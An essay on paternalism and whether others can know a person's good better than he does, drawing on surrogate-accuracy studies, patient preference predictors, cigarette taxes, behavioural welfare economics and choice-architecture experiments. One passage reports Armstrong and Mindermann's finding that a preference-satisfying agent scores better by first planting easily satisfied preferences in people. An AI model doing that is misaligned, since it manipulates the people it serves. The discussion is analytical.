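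The women in the experiment made their own predictions, and the stranger's verdict improved them. A third party who knew that verdict would have had no advantage over a woman once he had told her. The result is therefore a better argument for asking others than for letting them decide. A paternalist can reply that people don't ask. A large majority of the participants believed that the profile would be the better guide, and they still believed it after the profile had proved to be the worse one.

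### Relatives and doctors

When a patient can no longer make decisions, most American states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. These relatives ought to be much better informed than Mill's public, and they often care a great deal about the patient. To test their accuracy, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still answer, ask which treatments he would want, and separately ask the relative to predict his answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to come out of it. Researchers ask whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

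David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked did no better than those the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives.

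Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either, at least in the studies they reviewed. Later summaries are a little more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71% for surrogates, with a range of 33% to 100%, and includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were markedly more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, but no more accurate.

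A high accuracy score can be misleading when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who answered questions about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. Only five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified just one of them. A stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have scored 97.5%. In another scenario, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot instead, and their surrogates identified two. Across the study's four scenarios, agreement was 76.5%, barely more than one would expect by chance. The surrogates mostly knew what people in general want, so they usually misjudged the patients who wanted something else.

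*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Some mismatches may be failures to ask patients what they wanted or to write it down, rather than errors of judgement, but the effect on the patient is much the same.

All these tests count the patient's answer as correct, so they measure only how well someone else knows the patient's stated preferences. A wife who thinks "he would refuse, but he would be wrong to" gets credit only for predicting the refusal, though she might know his good better than he does. Still, it would be odd for her to be confident about what is best for him when she mispredicts his choices about a third of the time.

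The patients' own answers are not a perfect standard either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that around 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. Some preferences also rest on false beliefs. Doctors know more than most patients about what resuscitation can do, and The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions* notes that patients often overestimate it. Fewer than 20% of people whose hearts stop in hospital survive, and about 40% of the survivors have neurological damage. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who analysed a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over, warn that people who don't know such figures may make advance requests that don't fit their real preferences.

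### Predicting wishes by statistics

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a statistical rule might predict a patient's wishes as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very crude rule that contained no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

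Researchers have since built more refined predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict who would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. That figure needs to be compared with the share of people who wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, always guessing "yes" would be right 65% of the time. Because the models learn to predict stated wishes, they will also reproduce any false beliefs about survival behind those wishes.

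Language models might be able to use more personal evidence, such as a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave the 2023 model GPT-4 28 treatment choices by a cancer patient and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time, and did better when the options differed clearly. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team tested it on choices between donor kidneys. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier choice by the same patient to 80% with five.

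Newer models would probably do better, but the patients in both studies were synthetic, generated from statistical patterns in real patients' answers, and real people may be less orderly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of people's moral judgements about which patient should receive a kidney, found that language models hardly improved when they saw 20 of a person's decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when respondents had to choose one of the two patients, so the decisions contained enough information to predict the person, but the language models failed to use it.

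Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train a language model on a patient's own writings and records to estimate what he would choose. They admit that the estimate would be hard to check, because nobody can ask the patient while he is incapacitated, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed his preferences. They propose to test predictors on people who can still answer, which is how researchers already test relatives' predictions.

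Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that people can read any relevant evidence in the patient's records for themselves, and that without such evidence the model will produce a plausible guess from what other people want. This seems too quick, because the evidence can be scattered over thousands of messages, none of which settles anything alone, and a model might weigh it better than a tired relative would. But Marchegiani is right that a guess based on people in general can look like knowledge of the individual, and the stroke study shows who suffers when it does. The question is still theoretical for patients, since *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital has successfully put such a predictor into practice.

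### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

Another way to compare the two parties is to intervene and see whether people end up better off. Cigarette taxes are a useful test because economists disagree about whether smoking is a considered choice. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, set out two theories. In the first, smokers have weighed the pleasure against the future harm, including addiction, and a tax just makes something they like more expensive. In the second, they want to smoke less but can't make themselves do it, and a tax helps.

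The theories differ in how people discount the future. A consistent smoker multiplies a pleasure or harm that is k periods away by δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. A smoker with a self-control problem multiplies it by βδᵏ, where β is also below 1 and further discounts everything in the future. Suppose β is 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. A cigarette gives 3 units of pleasure at once and harms health by 4 units later. On Monday, the smoker halves both numbers when he thinks about Tuesday's cigarette. He compares 1.5 units of pleasure with 2 of harm and plans not to smoke. On Tuesday, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so he compares 3 with 2 and smokes. If a tax takes away 1.5 units of the pleasure, he compares 1.5 with 2 and sticks to his plan.

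Some evidence suggests that smokers are poor at predicting whether they will quit. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a finding that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had stopped by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expecting to quit did not predict quitting. Five years later, 74% of those who had expected to quit were smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue.

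Both theories imply that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more, so sales figures cannot decide between them. Gruber and Mullainathan looked at happiness instead, using American surveys from 1973 to 1998 and Canadian ones from 1985 to 1998. They could not simply compare smokers before and after a tax rise, because a tax makes some smokers quit and so changes who counts as one. They therefore estimated each person's probability of smoking, P, from facts such as age, education and income. Leaving out the controls for place, year and personal characteristics, their equation was

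unhappiness = a × tax + b × P + c × (tax × P).

The number c measures how much more a rise in cigarette tax changes the chance of being unhappy for likely smokers than for unlikely ones, and it was negative in both countries. Each extra cent of tax reduced likely smokers' chance of being unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada. On these figures, an American tax of 50 cents would reduce that chance as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Gruber and Mullainathan call the effects very large. They found no similar benefit from taxes on beer or petrol, so the result was probably not due to how the government spent the revenue.

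Later studies make the result look less secure. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, analysed answers from 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions. Higher cigarette prices made likely smokers, including those who wanted to quit, less satisfied with their lives. Bans on smoking in public places had little effect on people in general, but raised the satisfaction of smokers who wanted to quit. A ban may help these smokers because they are no longer surrounded by cigarettes in bars, a temptation that higher prices don't remove.

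Odermatt and Stutzer also point out that c measures only how the tax's effect on smokers differs from its effect on non-smokers. The full effect on someone certain to smoke is a + c, and in a British study they discuss, c was favourable but the sum was ambiguous. Gruber and Mullainathan had a reason to focus on c, since a may also reflect other changes in a state at the time it raised the tax. Even so, the evidence that taxes make smokers happier is weaker than their paper suggests, and weaker than the evidence for bans.

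Suppose the taxes do work on average. The government would then know something that many smokers don't, but it would have learned it by asking smokers how happy they were. It would still be acting on one of Mill's general presumptions, because a pensioner who has enjoyed a pipe for fifty years and doesn't want to stop pays the tax too.

### When the two disagree

An informed outsider overrides a person only when the two disagree, so the outsider's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often overriding will succeed. A tax on smoking is different because it applies whether or not people share the government's opinion of smoking.

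Imagine 100 decisions, each between two options, one of which is better for the subject. The subject picks the better option 80% of the time and the knower 90%, and their errors are independent. On average, the decisions divide as follows.

| | Knower right | Knower wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Subject wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The knower and the person disagree in 26 cases, and the knower is right in 18 of them (69%). A doctor can truthfully say she is right nine times out of ten, yet nearly a third of the patients she overrides will get the worse option, because most of her correct judgments come in cases where the patient would have chosen the same thing anyway.

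Always deferring to the knower still raises the number of good decisions from 80 to 90. Whether it leaves people better off depends on how much being overruled itself harms them. If the same amount is at stake in every decision, 18 good overrides and 8 bad ones produce a net gain of 10 times that amount, or about 38% of it for each of the 26 people overruled. If being overruled harms each person by more than that, the knower does more harm than good and premise 3 fails, even though premise 2 is true.

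Assuming that the two parties make mistakes independently does not favor the knower much. If they never made the same mistake, she would be right in 67% of their disagreements, about the same as under independence. If she went wrong only where the subject did too, she would be right in all of them, because her mistakes would never lead to an override.

A more serious problem is that people judge better in some cases than in others. Suppose the subject is right 95% of the time in half of the decisions and 65% in the other half, while the knower is right 90% of the time throughout. The subject's average is still 80%, and the knower is still right in 69% of the disagreements overall. But she is right in 83% of them where the subject judges badly and only 32% where he judges well. If he resists hardest where he judges well, she should be most reluctant to override him when he resists most. Gilbert's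 speed-daters show that confidence does not always go with accuracy, so she can't rely on his resistance alone to tell when he is right.

### Which facts favour which party

The question of who knows a person's good better is too general, because a single decision can depend on several kinds of fact. For example, a surgeon recommends that a singer with throat cancer have his larynx removed, which would give him the best chance of survival but take away his voice. The singer would rather have radiotherapy, which might preserve his voice.

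The surgeon knows more about the risks than the singer, who can't discover his chances by introspection and may have picked up wildly wrong ideas about them from a friend. But her advantage has limits. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) notes that doctors often either avoid precise forecasts or quote survival rates for everyone with the same diagnosis. The language models it tested can give estimates for individual patients, but their accuracy varies between types of cancer and between hospitals.

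Neither the singer nor his surgeon knows what living without a larynx is like. People who have had the operation can tell him the most about it, so he would do well to talk to several of them. He may be overestimating how miserable he would be, though healthy outsiders, including his surgeon, can make the same mistake about disabled lives. After the operation, he will know better than anyone how living without a larynx feels from day to day, even if he later remembers it inaccurately.

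The singer is better placed than the surgeon to judge his own tastes and aims. He knows whether he sings for the money, for the applause or because he can't imagine a day without it, and whether he would give up five years of life to keep singing. He might be wrong about some of this, as the young smokers were about what they would do. But the surgeon can find out most of it only by asking him, and her knowledge of other patients will mislead her if he is unusual.

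Some of these facts are also much easier to pass on than others. The surgeon can tell the singer his chances in a minute, and former patients can tell him about their lives in an afternoon. The singer would find it far harder to give the surgeon an accurate sense of what singing means to him. So outsiders can usually tell him what they know in the matters where they have the clearest advantage, and he then often knows most about the whole decision. The case for overriding him is stronger if he is unconscious, if there is no time to talk, or if he understands the facts and still can't act on them.

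## Can a person's real preferences be worked out from what they do?

Suppose the singer agrees to the operation and then misses three appointments. His surgeon may think that he wants to live but is too frightened to come. If so, she could say that she would be doing what he wants by having him brought in. But he would behave the same way if he wanted to keep his voice and found it easier to miss appointments than to argue with her.

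Defenders of overriding often claim, like the surgeon, that they are serving the person's own preferences after correcting an error, not imposing their own idea of a good life. If that is right, the knower doesn't need any opinion about what is worth wanting, and premise 2 becomes much easier to defend. But to correct the errors in someone's behaviour, she has to know which parts are errors, and that depends on what the person was trying to achieve.

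### The man who always takes the cake

Colin's canteen offers cake and fruit, and he always chooses cake. The obvious explanation is that he prefers cake and picks what he prefers. A health campaigner might say that he would really rather have fruit but can't resist sugar. A more far-fetched explanation also fits his behaviour: he loves fruit, loathes cake, and always picks what he likes least.

The perverse explanation, that Colin loathes cake and always acts against his own aims, is surprisingly hard to refute by watching him. If he pays extra for cake, he could be paying to get what he loathes. Even his saying that he loves cake doesn't refute it, because speech is also behavior, and a man who always acts against his own aims might misreport them too.

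Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can always find explanations like this. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer. They split an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, represents the person's aims by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is the person's way of turning aims into actions, including all his skills, biases and weaknesses. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what he does in each situation:

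p(R) = π.

An observer can learn how a person behaves (their policy, π), but she needs to know what the person wants (their reward function, R). Behavior depends both on what someone wants and on how they go about getting it. Different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior, just as different pairs of numbers multiply to twelve, so the observer can't work out R from π alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, so it produces π from R. The proof is trivial, as they say, but it has an important consequence. The observer can't solve the problem by watching Colin for longer, because the theorem already assumes that she knows π perfectly, including what he would do in situations that never arise.

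Here are three explanations that fit Colin's behaviour equally well.

| Colin's aims (R) | His way of choosing (p) | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| cake 1, fruit −1 | takes the option with the highest number | takes the cake |
| cake −1, fruit 1 | takes the option with the lowest number | takes the cake |
| cake 0, fruit 0 | takes the cake whatever his aims are | takes the cake |

The perfectly irrational Colin in the second row is the rational Colin in the first with both parts reversed. Any explanation has a reversed twin of this kind. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats every aim as if it were the contrary aim, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

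(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a set of aims fits someone's behaviour, the exactly opposite aims fit it too.

Suppose the observer has to order Colin's lunch and assumes nothing about how he chooses. If she orders the wrong dish, he gets −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. She can limit his expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, which gives him 0 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever an ignorant agent does, it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss on some set of aims.

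### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most people would dismiss the perverse Colin because the explanation seems absurdly complicated. Scientists also prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. On this measure, the perverse explanation is hardly more complicated than the obvious one, because "take the lowest" is no longer than "take the highest" and reversing all of Colin's aims adds only a minus sign.

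The simplest explanations are also useless. One is that Colin has no aims and just does what he does. Another is that at every moment he wants exactly what he then does, and so has never made a mistake. Both need little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how much Colin cares about his health and how far his resolve weakens when he is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. So someone who always preferred the simplest explanation would tend to reject the sensible ones.

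This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, and they conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are complex. But in any ordinary language, reversing the signs makes the program so little longer that we clearly can't use simplicity to work out whether Colin likes cake.

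Looking at how a person's brain reaches a decision might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. We could tell which if we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

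Brain scans are a long way from revealing a person's real preferences. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) discusses the striatum, a brain region whose activity is related to reward. High activity there does not directly measure welfare, because the signals depend on the context of the choice. An economist who used them to decide whether someone was better off with cake or fruit would still need a theory of which signals matter.

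### What the theorem leaves open

None of this means that Colin is as likely to hate cake as to love it. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour, and call these "normative assumptions". For example, most of us assume that people usually get what they want when it is right in front of them, and that they don't lie about cake for no reason. These assumptions are reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, will be enough to work out what someone wants.

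The economics paper *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that if a stable preference produces a person's choices, then under certain conditions a finite experiment can estimate that preference as precisely as one likes. If there is no such preference, the estimates may never converge, however many choices the experimenter collects.

If people usually take what they want, Colin probably wants the cake he takes. To conclude that he wants fruit, the campaigner has to add a more specific assumption, that Colin can't resist sugar, and she needs some reason to think so. Colin repeatedly asking the staff to hide the cake would be one. If her only reason is that fruit is healthier, she has assumed that Colin cares about health as much as she does.

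### "As judged by themselves"

For a long time, economists assumed that people choose what is best for them. On this assumption, if Norma would choose a salad over a sandwich, she is better off with the salad. Experiments have made the assumption hard to maintain. In one from 1990, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median price of $7.12. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at only $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the difference seems irrational, but that we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

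In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed that planners use "nudges", which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, for example by putting the fruit at the front of the counter. They said that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They thought that people often make bad decisions, meaning ones they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard resembles Railton's ideal adviser, but planners have to apply it to millions of people they have never met.

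The standard works well in some cases. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives two examples. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills, but he sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and has been unable to quit. Graphic pictures on the cigarette packets upset him so much that he finally stops, and he is glad too.

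Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. If her employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one and not wanted to switch either. Whichever plan she gets, she judges herself better off with it. Sunstein concedes that the standard does not select a plan for her. It still rules out plans she would dislike, but to choose among the rest, planners have to investigate her welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide actively.

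In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) argues that the difficulty goes deeper, because a person's judgement about which option is better can depend on how someone describes the choice. Sunstein also describes Thomas, who is unsure about an operation and whose decision will depend on what his doctor emphasises. If the doctor dwells on what Thomas could lose by refusing, he has the operation and is content. But Sugden points out that if Thomas reads a website stressing the risks shortly before the operation, he may then wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement therefore can't settle how the doctor ought to describe the choice.

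Sugden seems right about Thomas. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) states the point formally. If a person's preferences vary with the context, nobody can compare how well off she is in different situations without a "welfare selector", a rule for which of her preferences counts in which context. Thomas has not provided such a rule, so his doctor would have to supply one.

Counting preferences that the planner has helped to create is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertisements, which lead a naive observer to conclude from the sales that people really like the product. They show that an agent trying to satisfy someone's preferences can do better, by its own measure, if it first gives the person new ones that are very easy to satisfy, as long as it thinks there is some small chance that the new preferences are the real ones.

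### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to assume much less about what people really want. They propose that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule does not resolve conflicts between her choices. Suppose one student gave both answers about the mug, depending on how the experimenter put the question. The rule implies only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her.

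Ranges like this can be too wide to be useful, so Bernheim and Rangel also allow planners to discard choices that people make while confused. But it is hard to identify confusion without already knowing what the person wants. Economists often call a choice a mistake if it conflicts with someone's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) tries to avoid this circularity by defining a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen another option had she understood them.

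For example, Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow one, and takes it. If she would take the red box after looking again, she has made a mistake. If she would keep the yellow one because she likes pears more than apples, she was confused but chose correctly. In a more serious example, American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. An onlooker who pulls one back from a bus can be confident that the visitor did not want to be run over.

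Bernheim distinguishes judgements about means from what he calls direct judgements, which concern the things people care about for their own sake. He argues that behavioural economics has shown many judgements about means to be faulty, but no direct judgements. If Norma knows exactly what apples and pears are like and prefers pears, an economist may disagree, but he has no objective ground for calling his own view superior.

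Bernheim's approach cannot avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It assumes that people who understand their options try to choose what is best for them, and the perverse Colin does not. But this is about as modest an assumption as a planner could make. Bernheim also has a good answer to theorists who want to assume more. He imagines an economist who says that a man who never orders salad really prefers it but is always stopped by habit. If no situation would free the man from the habit, Bernheim suspects that the economist has invented the preference.

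*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) discusses earlier work showing that the rule can still give the wrong answer when people overlook some of their options. A shopper who would love a certain coat may never scroll far enough to see it when a cheaper one is on sale. She then never buys it when the cheaper one is available, so the rule ranks the cheaper one higher. Bernheim can reply that she was confused and that planners should discard her choices, but they would need evidence of what she saw. He suggests tracking people's eye movements or asking them afterwards what they remember.

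*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* assumes a particular pattern of inattention, which makes it possible to work out what people prefer from their ordinary purchases. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for starting from a model of how people go wrong. The answers are then only as good as the model, and people's choices may not be enough to test it. Bernheim gives an example in which two experts agree on a formula that predicts exactly what people choose from two quantities. One expert thinks the first quantity measures how much people like an option and the second how noticeable it is. The other thinks the reverse, so they disagree about what is good for people.

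### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea of correcting preferences, except in simple cases. They say that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell's errors would reveal what the agent wants. But psychologists have found no such agent, and there is no reason to expect that a person's preferences would be complete and consistent if he stopped making mistakes.

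They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find out what he really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't work out from logic or nutrition how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If he has no settled view about that, he makes no error by taking whatever is in front. In that case, even after removing all of Joe's mistakes, the planner still doesn't know which to put at the front.

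Sunstein accepts that a busy person might grab the first item without making an error, but thinks that in many ordinary cases nudges affect only people who are biased or badly informed. This is a fair reply in the case of Luke, who has a plan and forgets it, but it doesn't help with Joe, who may have no plan.

Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" of this kind are a fiction. In his view, people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently on different occasions. His rule allows for this by leaving some comparisons undecided. He answered Sugden's later criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), which also sets out limitations of Sugden's approach. Sugden holds that economists should care about people's opportunities rather than their preferences.

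*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defense of correcting preferences, based on structural rationality, which means that a person's attitudes fit together. This defense doesn't need the dubious psychological assumption of an inner agent who reasons perfectly. But there is usually more than one way to make inconsistent preferences consistent.

The statistician Leonard Savage experienced this himself, in a case that Infante and colleagues discuss. He had to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He preferred the certain money. He then had to choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and preferred the bigger prize. According to the standard theory of rational choice, which Savage had helped to develop, a person should multiply the value of each outcome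 by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth a, and $2,500,000 be worth b. His first preference implies that

a > 0.10b + 0.89a, and so 0.11a > 0.10b.

His second implies that 0.10b > 0.11a. Both can't be true.

Savage thought it over, decided that the second choice was the mistake, and reversed it. But another person with the same preferences could just as well have reversed the first, because the theory rules out making both choices but doesn't determine which one to change.

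Unlike Savage, an unconscious patient cannot decide for himself. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for treating such a patient when he has earlier answered a survey about medical risks. If his answers conflict with the standard theory, the doctor estimates how far his treatment of probabilities departs from it, corrects for the departure, and acts on the preferences that remain. Infante and colleagues point out that the patient need not have misjudged the probabilities, since the survey states them. They accept that a doctor may have to adjust inconsistent answers to reach a decision, but she should not tell the family that she has discovered what the patient really wanted.

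In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that even where people have settled preferences, a planner would also have to know how strong each bias is, how different biases interact, what people already do to control themselves, and how much all of this varies from person to person. The smoker in the earlier example gets 3 units of pleasure from a cigarette and 4 units of later harm, and discounts the future by half. A tax worth 1.5 units helps him keep to his plan not to smoke. His neighbour has the same discount rate but gets 5 units of pleasure. Even a day ahead, she weighs 2.5 units of pleasure against 2 of harm and plans to smoke. She still smokes under the tax, and it makes her poorer.

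### Which corrections are safest?

The least controversial corrections concern plain facts and slips. Sugden, one of the harshest critics of nudging, does not object to reminding Luke about his pills or giving people information they need. Infante and colleagues also accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it has to for the same electricity. These judgements rest on assumptions, such as that people would rather pay less, but hardly anyone would reject them. The person being corrected can usually check the correction too. If someone tells Norma that the yellow box contains pears and she keeps it, she wants the pears.

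Ted's case requires a more debatable assumption, that his wish to quit has more authority than his decision to light up. Ted says so himself, which is good evidence. But economists often assume that the long-term view is correct even when nobody has said so. Bernheim suspects that economists who assume this may simply have succeeded through hard work and want other people to live the same way. He points out that people on their deathbeds tend to regret working too much.

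It is also unclear how many people are like Ted. In a survey of about 200 people, Sunstein found that 70% agreed they had a self-control issue. Sugden replies that the question covered every issue, large or small, and began by saying that many people have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, whose "panic button" let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. Gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is a small share of the customers, though most customers may not have had a problem. Those who pressed the button gave much better evidence of what they wanted than a planner could get by watching them bet.

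There may be nothing to correct in the choices of Mary, Thomas and Joe. Somebody still has to choose a default plan, describe the operation and arrange the counter, and it is sensible to do so with people's health in mind, but the planner is then acting on his own view of what is good for them. If Colin knows what cake does to him, has no wish to stop and takes another slice, the campaigner who says that he really wants the fruit is also relying on her own view of his good, by ranking health above pleasure on his behalf.

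The surgeon can find out more about the singer without forcing him, for example by offering him a sedative or asking a friend to come with him. If he accepts, fear was probably keeping him away. If he turns down every such offer, she could still insist that he is too frightened to accept help, but with each refusal she would have less reason to believe it.

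## Do people who decide for others put their own values in place of theirs?

The health campaigner couldn't learn what Colin wanted just by watching him eat cake, so she had to add assumptions, and her own tastes were the easiest source. She is projecting when she treats her own preferences or values as evidence of what is good for somebody else.

Projecting your own values onto other people often works. Someone who hates toothache can safely assume that a stranger hates it too. Projection is less safe where people differ, and someone who knows more and wants to override another person has usually found a point on which the two of them differ.

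### Removing a stranger's options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 participants in Cologne the power to restrict what a later participant could choose. They call the first group choice architects and the second choosers. An architect saw three pairs of payments, such as these:

| Option | Today | In six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
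| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 |

She decided which of them the chooser could have, and had to leave him at least one.

The design rules out several innocent reasons for removing an option. An architect who only wanted to warn the chooser could write him a message, or click a button that put a red asterisk beside an option and told him that an earlier participant advised against it. Removing an option couldn't spare him temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and then received the available one he had ranked highest. Her decision also didn't affect her pay.

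Even so, 15% of architects removed the middle option from this menu and 31% removed the least patient one. Across four similar menus, architects removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. Some 38% of architects never removed anything. When architects removed an option, they said in 65% of cases that this was better for the chooser. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." In about a quarter of cases they said that it made the chooser worse off, so not every restriction was paternalistic.

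Some people may intervene just because they enjoy being in charge. To test this, Ambuehl and colleagues ran a version in which the chooser received both payments on the same day, one in euros and the other in tokens. Only he knew how many euros his tokens were worth. An architect might still worry that he would make a mistake, but she had no grounds for disputing the value he put on a token. The share of rounds in which architects removed an option and called this helpful fell from 26% to 12%. Much of the intervention therefore seems to have come from disapproval of what choosers wanted.

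The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience whatever its cause. Economists would probably guess that they were trying to protect people from the temptation of immediate money, the same kind of temptation that leads a smoker to break a resolution made the day before. If so, they should have removed options less often when the experimenters delayed every payment by a week, since none of the money was then immediate, but they removed them slightly more often.

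The architects did take some account of the individual. They let a chooser take more money early if he said he was impatient and happy about it than if he said he was impatient and often regretted his decisions. The average difference was 31 cents.

### Ideals or weaknesses?

People can project either their own mistakes or their own ideals onto others. A smoker who wishes she could quit projects her mistakes if she supports a tobacco tax because she assumes that other smokers share her weakness. A woman who has never seen the point of cigarettes projects her ideals if she supports the tax because she assumes that smokers would lose little by giving them up.

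Ambuehl and colleagues distinguished projected ideals from projected weaknesses by looking at what architects chose for themselves. An architect who chooses patiently for herself probably has patient ideals and gives in to few temptations. If she projects her ideals, she will demand more patience from a chooser than an impatient architect would. If she projects her weaknesses, she will demand less, because she has few to project. If she relies only on accurate facts about choosers in general, her demands will be unrelated to her own choices.

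The architects, who decided which options choosers would have, had made their own choices online several days earlier and in a different format, so that they couldn't simply copy their answers. Among architects who removed at least one option, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, a fifth of the largest difference the experiment allowed. This suggests that the architects were applying their own ideals to the choosers.

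In a later stage, every architect had to pick a single option for the chooser. Patient architects again picked more patient options, and this was just as true of those who had never removed any options. So even the people who had left strangers' choices alone judged a stranger's good by their own ideals, though they had not acted on that judgement when they could choose whether to intervene.

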